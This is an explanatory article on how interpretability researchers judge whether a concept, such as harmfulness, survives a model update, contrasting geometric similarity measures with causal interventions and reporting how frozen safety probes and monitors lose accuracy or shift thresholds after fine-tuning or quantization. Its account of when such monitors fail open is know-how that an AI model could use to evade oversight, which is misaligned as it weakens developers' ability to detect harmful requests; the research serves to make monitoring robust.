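# When a concept in a neural network counts as the same after the model is updated: geometric and causal-role tests

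## Model versions, concepts and the two tests

A neural network, such as a large language model, turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can inspect the intermediate results. Interpretability researchers search these results for patterns that represent concepts, such as a request being harmful or a statement being false, and developers build tools that rely on those patterns. But developers often compress a deployed model, train it further or replace it. Anyone who relied on a pattern in the old version then has to decide whether the new version contains the same concept. The two main ways to decide are a geometric test, which examines where the concept lies among the network's other representations, and a causal-role test, which examines what produces the concept and what effects it has.

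Suppose a company runs a chat model. A team there labels a few hundred requests as harmful or benign and trains a small classifier on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes them. The team sets the classifier to flag 1% of benign requests, a rate the company accepts. Some months later, the company replaces the model with a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further on a narrower set of data. The classifier keeps running with its old settings, but its inputs now come from a model it wasn't trained on.

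Shire and Kim (2026) study this situation in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, and state that they assume the classifier is left unchanged when the model is updated. Such classifiers are used in practice, however. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed the deployment of such classifiers in Google's user-facing models, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines them with separate classifier models.

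### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is that total at one layer for one input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or equivalently a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

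Single numbers in the vector are often hard to interpret, because one number may respond to several unrelated concepts. So researchers look for directions, which are lines in the space along which a concept varies. To find a direction for harmfulness, they commonly average the activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless prompts, which gives a vector *v*. The dot product *v*·*h* multiplies *v* and an activation *h* entry by entry and sums the products, measuring how far *h* extends along *v*. Concepts need not all lie along straight lines. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that they do as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

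A linear probe puts a direction to work as a classifier. Its score for an activation is

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where training on labelled examples fixes the weights *w* and the offset *b*. Add a threshold *T*, flag every prompt whose score reaches *T*, and the probe becomes a monitor. It costs very little to run, since the model computes *h* anyway.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a probe ranks prompts. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC does not depend on the threshold *T*. The monitor's performance for the company does, and is described by its operating point, which consists of the false-positive rate (the share of benign prompts flagged) and the true-positive rate (the share of harmful prompts flagged) at *T*.

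An update can leave the AUC unchanged but change which prompts the monitor flags at a fixed threshold. Suppose three benign prompts score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and two harmful prompts score 0.8 and 1.5. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–benign pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of *T* = 1, the monitor catches one harmful prompt and raises no false alarms. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but all five prompts exceed the threshold and the monitor flags them all. In Shire and Kim's terms, the monitor fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open when the rate drops to half or less.

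A probe is an external readout that people attach to a network, and nothing in the network depends on it. The network's own readouts are the later layers and output weights, which use what the earlier layers computed. A probe can score well on information that those later layers never use, which is why Barez and colleagues accept probing as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not as evidence that the model uses it.

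Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by intervening while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as expected for that concept, for instance towards refusal. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Ablating a direction gives *h* − (*h*·*v*/‖*v*‖²)*v*, which removes the part of the activation along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run or another version of the model. If ablating *v* changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that something along *v* mattered, though an imprecise ablation can damage other concepts too. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, because the network may carry the same information in another way.

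### Concept, vector and label

It is easy to run together three things that an update can pull apart.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. A concept need not match any category that people have a word for.

The vector represents the concept in one version of the model, at one layer. It is rarely the only representation, and other layers and directions may hold the same information. Even at a single layer, the weights *w* of a trained probe and the difference of averages *v* are usually different vectors, though a researcher would call both "harmfulness". A change in the vector therefore doesn't by itself show that the concept has changed.

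The label is the word that researchers attach to a vector, and it can be wrong from the start. If alarming words occur only in the harmful half of a training set, a "harmfulness" probe may have learned to detect alarming words. If so, it will flag "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. A subtler mistake, made in many studies, is to treat the direction associated with a model's refusals as its representation of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that these are two concepts with two directions, one for whether the request is harmful and one for whether the model is about to refuse it. A mislabelled vector can pass through an update intact, so showing that the old and new versions have the same concept doesn't show that its label is correct.

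### What a new version leaves in place

Model updates vary widely in how much they change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses "update" for changes that alter a model's weights or numerical precision but keep its architecture and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Layer 12 of the old version therefore has an obvious counterpart in layer 12 of the new one. The definition excludes a successor trained from scratch.

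| Kind of change | What it alters | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The precision of the stored weights, for instance 4 bits each instead of 16 | Architecture, tokenizer, and the learned weights up to rounding |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters | Adds small trainable matrices beside the weights | Architecture, tokenizer, and the original weights underneath |
| Distillation into an existing base model | Potentially every weight of the base | The base's architecture and tokenizer |
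| Later checkpoint of one training run | Potentially every weight | Architecture, tokenizer, and the run's starting point |
| New pretraining run | Everything the network learned, and often its size and tokenizer | Nothing by necessity |

The usual adapter method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) describes it as changing a layer that computes *WX* from its input *X* into one that computes *WX* + α*BAX*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, two thin matrices, and leaves *W* fixed. For a square *W* with 4,096 rows and an adapter of rank 16, *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*. The adapter therefore takes little storage, but the product *BA* is as large as *W* and can shift every entry of it, so the small number of trained values does not by itself mean that activations stay close to where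 they were. An engineer can also merge the adapter by adding α*BA* to *W*, or train it on top of a quantized model, a combination known as QLoRA.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In classical distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. In sequence distillation, as *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains, it trains on text that the teacher produced. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studies students trained on text, each of which began as an existing base model. Such a student gets its starting weights from the base model and only its training text from the teacher. A researcher who has found a concept in the base model therefore knows which layer of the student to examine first, but one who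 has found it in a teacher with a different architecture does not.

Checkpoints are snapshots of one network during training, but Barez and colleagues point out that different checkpoints may organise their activations along different axes, so a feature found at one does not automatically have a counterpart at another. A new pretraining run can also change the size of the activations. If the old activations have 4,096 entries and the new ones have 5,120, the old probe's dot product with the new activations is undefined.

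Product names are a poor guide to whether two models differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products that share the same weights but have different safeguards. A finding about the activations of one already applies to the other.

### Four things to carry over

The team in the example may mean any of four things when it asks whether its work is still valid after the update, and one can fail while the others hold.

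Most immediately, the company wants the frozen detector to keep working, with the same *w*, *b* and *T* giving error rates on the new activations close to those it accepted. Duan describes this reliance as an implicit contract that the representation under the probe stays stable. Tsatsos states a related assumption more exactly, that the successor represents harmfulness in nearly the same way as its base model, so a linear probe trained on the base can still tell harmful and harmless prompts apart in the successor. This assumption covers the ranking of prompts but not the threshold.

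The team may instead care about the claim that the model represents harmfulness at all. The natural check is then to train a fresh probe on the new version. If the fresh probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the new version still contains the information, but the old vector no longer detects it.

Only interventions can support the further claim that the model acts on harmfulness. Fine-tuning might stop a model from refusing harmful requests while leaving it fully able to tell them from benign ones. The company would then need the monitor more than before, and it would still work equally well.

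The last item is the explanation of how the model gets from a harmful request to a refusal: which layers detect the harm, which components pass the signal on, and where the signal becomes a refusal. Researchers call this kind of explanation a circuit. It can become outdated even though the behaviour stays the same, if other components take over the work. The monitor can also fail while the circuit remains intact, since a uniform shift in scores is enough to make its threshold wrong.

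### Where the tests disagree

A concept is the same in two model versions under the geometric test if its distances or angles to other representations are unchanged, up to a class of transformations that the tester has to state. It is the same under the causal-role test if the same inputs produce it and it has the same effects on later computation and output. A concept can pass both tests, only one of them, or neither.

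| | Role same | Role changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Geometry same** | Both tests find the same concept | The model still tells harmful requests apart, but no longer refuses them |
| **Geometry changed** | The representation has bent, and later layers have adjusted to it | Both tests find a different concept |

An imaginary network with two numbers per activation can illustrate both cases in which the tests disagree. Each activation is (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures how harmful a request is and *b* measures how medical it is. In later layers, *a* determines whether the network refuses and *b* determines whether it recommends a doctor. The directions representing the two concepts are at right angles.

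Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation to (*a*, *a* + *b*). Harmfulness then moves the activation along (1, 1) and medical content along (0, 1), so the angle between them shrinks to 45 degrees. If the later layers also learn to subtract the first number from the second, they recover *b* exactly and every output stays the same. The concepts keep their causal roles, but their geometry counts as changed unless the tester permits this kind of skew. Now suppose fine-tuning leaves the activation at (*a*, *b*) but sets the weight from *a* to refusal to zero. All distances and angles stay the same, but the model now answers harmful requests.

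The disagreement also occurs beyond the toy example. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for two-layer linear networks that one function can arise from different hidden representations and that the same representations can support different functions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, divide the measures in the literature in a similar way, into those that compare activations and those that compare outputs. Comparing outputs is close to testing causal role but less strict, because two versions may refuse exactly the same requests even if one detects harm and the other matches keywords.

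Whether the frozen detector still works does not reliably match the result of either test. In the skewed network, a probe that reads the first number still detects harm, but a medical probe that reads the second number now scores *a* + *b* and may flag harmful requests with nothing medical in them. In the network that has stopped refusing, both probes work perfectly. If an update rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, from (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), and later layers are rotated to match, every distance, angle and output stays the same. The concept then passes the causal-role test and a geometric test that permits rotations, but the old harmfulness probe now reads −*b* and no longer detects harmfulness.

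## The geometric test: what has to stay unchanged

The geometric test is a family of tests that differ in which changes they ignore. For example, a rotated network still has the same concepts only if the tester permits rotations. Klabunde and colleagues give the general form. The tester runs the same *n* inputs through both versions of the network and stacks the activations at one layer as the rows of two matrices, *X* for the old version and *Y* for the new one. The tester then picks a class of transformations and counts the two representations as equivalent if some transformation in the class turns *X* into *Y*. Real activations never match exactly, so the tester uses a similarity measure to score how close they come. A measure suits a class if applying any transformation in the class to *X* or *Y* leaves the score unchanged.

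An example with three points in a plane shows how much the choice matters. Suppose three prompts have the activations *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = (0, 1) in the old version. The distance from *b* to *a* is 0.63 and the distance from *b* to *c* is 0.89, so *a* is the nearest neighbour of *b*. An old probe with weights *w* = (1, 0) returns the first coordinate, so it scores the prompts 1, 0.8 and 0.

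### From identical vectors to any affine map

The strictest test requires *Y* = *X*: each input must produce the same numbers in the same coordinates. Every frozen probe then keeps its scores. The usual measure is the cosine similarity *h*·*h*′/(‖*h*‖‖*h*′‖) between the old activation *h* and the new activation *h*′ for the same input, averaged over inputs. The cosine similarity is 1 when *h* and *h*′ point in the same direction.

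A looser test permits rotations, reflections and reorderings of the coordinates (*Y* = *XQ* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*), which preserve every distance and angle. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) defend ignoring these transformations because, if the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals.

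Procrustes distance applies this test directly. It looks for the rotation that brings the old activations closest to the new ones and reports what is left over:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min over *Q* of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no search. After subtracting each column's mean from *X* and *Y*, it computes

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

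Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator of centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, which hold the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs in each version of the model. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when the activations are shifted or uniformly scaled.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, also compares tables of this kind. In the version used in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), each entry is the dissimilarity between two inputs, *D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), and the score is the correlation between the old and new tables. Wu and colleagues describe RSA as unaffected by rotation, but Klabunde and colleagues point out that this depends on the dissimilarity chosen. Rotation can change the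 score in the correlation version, because correlation subtracts each activation's average over its coordinates, and rotation can change that average.

Rotating the three points anticlockwise by 30 degrees moves them to (0.87, 0.50), (0.39, 0.92) and (−0.50, 0.87). All the distances are unchanged, the Procrustes distance is 0 and CKA is 1. But the old probe now scores the prompts 0.87, 0.39 and −0.50, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 stops flagging *b*. A clockwise rotation by the same angle gives 0.87, 0.99 and 0.50, which also changes the ranking by putting *b* above *a*. Passing the rotation test guarantees that the old probe, rotated along with the activations, would give the old scores, but computing this rotated probe, *w*′ = *Q*ᵀ*w*, requires finding *Q*.

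The loosest test in common use permits any invertible affine map, *Y* = *XA* + **1***t*ᵀ. Such a map can rotate, stretch and skew the space, and then adds the same vector *t* to every activation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) suits these maps. It finds the weighted sum of the old coordinates and the weighted sum of the new ones that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

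The argument for a test as permissive as affine equivalence is that the next layer can undo the map. If that layer multiplies its input by *W*, replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A*⁻¹*W* leaves its result unchanged. A newly trained linear probe can also recover the old scores, up to a constant, by using the weights *A*⁻¹*w*. The skewed network with the harmful and medical coordinates passes this test but fails the rotation test.

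Kornblith and colleagues reject the affine test anyway. They argue that training is sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, so an affine test discards information when it ignores the relative sizes of directions. Their most practical objection is that, as they prove, every measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives every representation the same score when the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and the activations are linearly independent. A team that compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a few hundred prompts has this problem, because the layer has 4,096 dimensions. The three-point example has a similar problem, because an affine map can carry any three points that are not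 on a line to any other three.

Stretching the second axis of the original points by a factor of 3 causes the opposite problem. Point *a* does not move, but *b* moves to (0.8, 1.8) and *c* to (0, 3). The nearest neighbour of *b* is now *c*, at a distance of 1.44, compared with 1.81 for *a*. The Procrustes distance is about 2.3, and no rotation can undo the change. Yet the old probe, which uses only the first coordinate, still scores the prompts 1, 0.8 and 0. CKA is 0.97, which many people would interpret as "the same".

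### Neighbours and anchors

A measure that summarises a whole layer in one number can miss this kind of change, but local tests check for it directly. The simplest lists each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both versions, divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on either, and averages the results. With *k* = 1, the stretch leaves the neighbours of *a* and *c* unchanged and replaces the only neighbour of *b*, so the average overlap is 2/3. Another test still compares similarity tables but scores each input separately, so a tester can see which prompts moved. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) does this with a measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

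One can also fix a set of anchor examples and describe every other input by its angles to them. With *a* and *c* as anchors, *b* has the coordinates (36.9°, 53.1°). Rotation preserves both angles, while the stretch changes them to (66.0°, 24.0°).

| What has to stay the same | A suitable measure | Rotation by 30° | Second axis stretched by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors, in the same coordinates | Cosine between old and new activations | Fails | Fails |
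| Distances and angles | Procrustes distance, CKA | Passes | Fails |
| Everything up to an affine map | CCA | Passes | Passes |
| Nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap | Passes | Fails |
| Angles to anchors | Difference in the angles | Passes | Fails |
| *Scores of the old probe* | | *Change* | *Stay the same* |

No test in the table matches the bottom row. The rotation test gives the wrong result in both cases if the tester wants to know whether the frozen probe still works.

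### Metric, layer and inputs

The cosine between old and new activations is the easiest of these measures to compute and to misread. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine in four older language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A handful of the 768 coordinates dominated it in the later layers. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. With those numbers, an update could replace the other 767 coordinates with unrelated values and the cosine between old and new activations would still be about 0.99.

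The large coordinates' dominance of the cosine would matter less if they also had the most effect on the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. They found that the large coordinates did not have a dominant effect. They then standardised the coordinates by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, after which cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. But standardising stretches some axes and shrinks others, so it also involves a choice about which distances count.

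In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, separately on four tasks and compared its activations on held-out examples before and after. The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.960. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on the original model and held fixed. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. The cosine similarities between the feature strengths before and after fine-tuning fell much further.

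| Fine-tuning task | Layer | Cosine of activations | Cosine of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| | 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Neither column is enough to determine how much changed. The raw figure means little without the cosine between unrelated inputs at the same layer, which can be high (it averaged 0.98 in one layer of XLNet). The feature figure probably exaggerates the change, since this kind of autoencoder sets a feature to zero below a threshold and a small movement can switch it off. It also relies on a dictionary that wasn't fitted to the new model. The table does show that two reasonable measures can give very different results for the same update. The results also depend on the layer, with much less change at layer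 7 than at layer 22.

Distance can be measured in a straight line or along the surface on which the activations lie. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Rolling changes the straight-line distances, so Procrustes and CKA report a large change, but distances along the surface stay the same. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue that distances along the surface are more informative about computation, and they build a measure on them. At each input they take *G* = *J*ᵀ*J*, where the matrix *J* describes how the activation moves when the input changes slightly. To compare two networks at an input, they take the ratio of one network's squared stretch to the other's in each direction. If *λ*₁ and *λ*ₘ are the largest and smallest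 ratios, the difference is 1 − √(*λ*ₘ/*λ*₁), which they average over inputs. A rotation scores 0 and the stretch by 3 scores 1 − √(1/9) = 2/3. Their measure separated networks trained in two regimes known to compute differently, which the common measures scored as highly similar. For a linear probe, though, straight-line geometry is the relevant kind, because the probe reads coordinates of the surrounding space and rolling up the sheet would ruin it.

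To rank the measures, Wu and colleagues grouped 35 vision models by architecture and training method and tested how clearly each measure separated pairs within a group from pairs across groups. Their index divides the difference between the average within-group and across-group similarities by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, while measures that fit an arbitrary linear map from one model to the other separated the groups less well. This is some support for the stricter measures, but recognising a model's family is a different task from recognising a concept after an update. A measure could excel at the first because it responds to architectural traits unrelated to harmfulness.

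The set of inputs matters as much as the measure. With only *a* and *b* in the test set, CKA is always 1, because two points have no shape beyond the distance between them. With a large and varied set, a change to one concept barely affects the score. Suppose activations vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions, and an update completely erases the one for harmfulness. Linear CKA falls only to √0.99, or about 0.995. High similarity across a whole layer is very weak evidence about any particular concept in it, so testing for harmfulness requires inputs that differ mainly in harmfulness.

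### Probes that read angles to anchors

A more demanding way to test for one concept is to build a probe that sees nothing but the geometry, and then move it. Bakker and Louizos (2026) do this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using a construction from Moschella and colleagues (2023). They describe a prompt *x* by its angles to *k* anchors:

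*r*(*x*) = [*θ*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, *θ*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ))], with *θ*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u*·*v* / ‖*u*‖‖*v*‖).

Layer 12 of one model has no obvious counterpart in an unrelated one, so in the main version of the method *h* is the activations of all layers joined end to end. The resulting vector of angles has *k* entries, 300 or 600 in the main experiments, whatever the size of the model. A linear probe is trained on these angles in a source model, frozen, and applied to the angles in a target model. The target model has to process the anchors once, but no labels are needed for it.

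Bakker and Louizos tested this on three tasks. On trivia questions, the probe predicts either the option the model will choose or the correct one. On safety, it predicts whether a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, will label the model's reply unsafe. For these two tasks they used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the third task, the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution whether the final answer will be right. For this they used four models that could solve enough of the problems. Each model served as the target in turn, and they chose the source probe that did best on the other source models.

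| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe trained on the target | Anchored probe trained on the target | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
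| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The share of above-chance AUC retained after the move is (AUC of the moved probe − 0.5)/(AUC of the target's own anchored probe − 0.5). It averaged 85.0% for safety, 88.1% for mathematics, 90.7% for correct trivia answers and 99.1% for the model's own choice of answer. Equal dimensions alone can't explain these results. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, so an ordinary probe for one will run on the other, but on the trivia tasks such probes averaged an AUC of 0.480, no better than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 0.940.

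For a working monitor, the losses are larger. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the target's own anchored probe caught 82.0% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and the moved probe caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the rate fell from 65.9% to 53.0%. Fixing the false-positive rate on the target also requires setting a new threshold there, so these figures don't show whether the old threshold would still work.

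After comparing unrelated models, Bakker and Louizos tested updates to a single model, using the set-up from Duan's study. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming, and fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught refusal. Ordinary single-layer probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the 3B model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7B model. Anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3B model and about 0.01 or less on the 7B model. When the models were only quantized, the anchored probes lost at most 0.004.

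Joining six layers probably accounts for much of the anchored probes' benefit. Anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model, losing up to 13 points. The benefit doesn't seem to come from angles staying the same when fine-tuning rotates the space. In the main version of the experiment, the anchors kept their activations from the old model, so a rotation of the new activations would have changed every angle to them. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model would have cancelled a rotation, but for the six-layer probes it made little difference in most settings, and in one it raised the loss on the 3B model from 3.6 to 6.5 points. Using cosines instead of angles roughly doubled the six-layer probes' losses on the 3B model, even though the two carry the same information.

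Moved probes did not always work on the new model. A mathematics probe moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI outside the pool that supplied the probes, scored 0.524, close to chance. An anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787, so the angles contained the information. Probes moved from the other models to Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.464 on TruthfulQA, although its own probe worked well. A probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 0.948 on MMLU, against 0.960 for the large model's own probe, but a probe moved the other way scored 0.505.

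Across the trivia tasks, probes transferred better into models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.976. But a developer needs labelled answers to measure accuracy, and moving a probe was meant to avoid labelling. Bakker and Louizos therefore looked for a substitute in the geometry, some of which the models do share. When they hid which anchor was which and matched the anchors of two models by their mutual distances alone, they recovered 20.7% of the identities, against 0.16% by chance. But the overall agreement between the two models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with the AUC of moved safety probes. CKA did not predict the AUC reliably either, partly because it gives a pair of models the same score in both directions, while transfer can work well in one direction and badly in the other. On BeaverTails, the anchored probe from Llama-3.1-8B scored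 0.829 on Mistral-7B, and the one from Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B.

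## The causal-role test: what the concept has to go on doing

Tripling the second coordinate of the three example points fails every geometric test except the affine one. Whether the network behaves differently depends on what its later layers do with the activations. Suppose that in the old version these layers add the two coordinates, and the sum measures the network's tendency to refuse. This readout has weights (1, 1), so *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = (0, 1) score 1, 1.4 and 1. The stretch moves *b* to (0.8, 1.8) and *c* to (0, 3). If the same update changes the readout to (1, 1/3), the scores are again 1, 1.4 and 1, and every output stays the same.

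A causal role has two parts. The first is the function from inputs to the state, *z*(*x*), which here is the value of the second coordinate for each prompt. The second is the state's effect on later computation, meaning what the network would output if *z* had some other value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this kind of analysis as a chain of three variables: input, intermediate state and output. A concept has the same role in two versions of the network if a one-to-one relabelling of the values of *z* makes both parts match across the versions on the inputs tested. In the example, the relabelling is multiplication by 3.

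Philosophers define representation in a related way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle (the internal activity) from the content (the condition that activity represents). In these terms, the stretch changes the vehicle but not the content.

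### Intervening on a state

The basic measure of a state's role is its indirect effect. The tester chooses an output measure *m*, such as the refusal score, runs the model on an input *x*, runs it again with the state forced to a new value *z*′, and subtracts:

IE = *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*′)) − *m*(*x*).

The symbol "do" means that the tester sets the value directly and then runs the later layers on it. Setting the second coordinate of *b* to 0 in the old version lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.8, an indirect effect of −0.6. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the scores in the opposite order, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the total effect.

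Ablation, patching and steering differ in where *z*′ comes from. Ablation can use 0, an average over many inputs, or values from unrelated inputs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studies gender bias, patches by editing the input, recording the value *z* takes, and putting only that value into the run on the unedited input. The table applies all three interventions to *b* in the example.

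| Intervention on *b* | Score, old version | Score, stretched version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ablation: set the second coordinate to 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Patching: copy the second coordinate from *c* in the same version | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Steering: add 0.6 to the second coordinate | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Patching between versions: insert the old activation of *b* | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The two versions agree when the new value is 0 or comes from the version being tested, but disagree when the value is carried over in the old version's units. Adding 1.8 instead of 0.6 would restore the steering effect, so a tester who reused the old steering vector would wrongly conclude that the role had changed. Ablation can mislead in the same way when the direction is oblique to the axes, because the formula contains a dot product, which depends on angles. For example, ablating (1, 1) brings the score of *b*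 to 0 in the old version but to −0.33 in the stretched one.

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to cause a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs that direction to produce it. Suppose the later layers compute refusal from the first coordinate alone, and the second coordinate records how formal a prompt is. If the harmful prompts in the labelled set also happen to be more formal, the difference of averages might be *v* = (1, 3). Adding *v* to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) raises the first coordinate by 1 and can trigger a refusal. But ablating *v* from a casually worded harmful prompt at (1, 0) leaves (0.9, −0.3), and the model still refuses.

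This happens in real models. A 2026 experiment on safety probes added ablation to the usual detection and steering tests, to check whether the model needs the direction. It covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several families of open models. All the directions could steer the models' behaviour. Ablating the difference of averages for refusal in Gemma-2 should have made refusals rarer, but it made them 3 percentage points more frequent. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, passed the check there. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the difference of averages reduced the behaviour, while ablating the logistic-regression direction did nothing. Since each method failed in one of these cases, neither reliably finds a direction that the model needs.

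### External and internal readouts

An external readout shows that information is available, but only an internal readout shows that the network uses it. The difference matters for updates because training can change a representation and the network's readout of it together, as when the readout weights changed from (1, 1) to (1, 1/3). A frozen probe stays the same, so one that read the second coordinate would now score *b* at 1.8 instead of 0.6, although the concept does what it did before.

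Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found information that a network held but did not use. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in a picture. The model keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and a summary vector from which it reads the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vector for a patch containing a shape, but replacing that vector with one from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count from these vectors poorly, yet replacing them did change the answer. Moving one shape's vector from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both pictures had a shape in that place.

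A plausible explanation, which Huang and Chang call preliminary, is that the summary vector collects the count from the patches partway through the network, after which the count in the patches can no longer affect the output. Their results also suggest that it is risky to rely on interventions alone. With three or four shapes, the interventions moved the answer towards the other picture's count but did not reliably reach it, so a vector can affect the answer without carrying an accurate count.

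Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the two readouts overlap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual statements falsely with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe for truth, with weight vector *w*. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features, each with a strength *f*ᵢ and a direction *d*ᵢ. They ranked the features by |*w*·*d*ᵢ|, the weight the probe gives them, and again by how much a small change in *f*ᵢ moves the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

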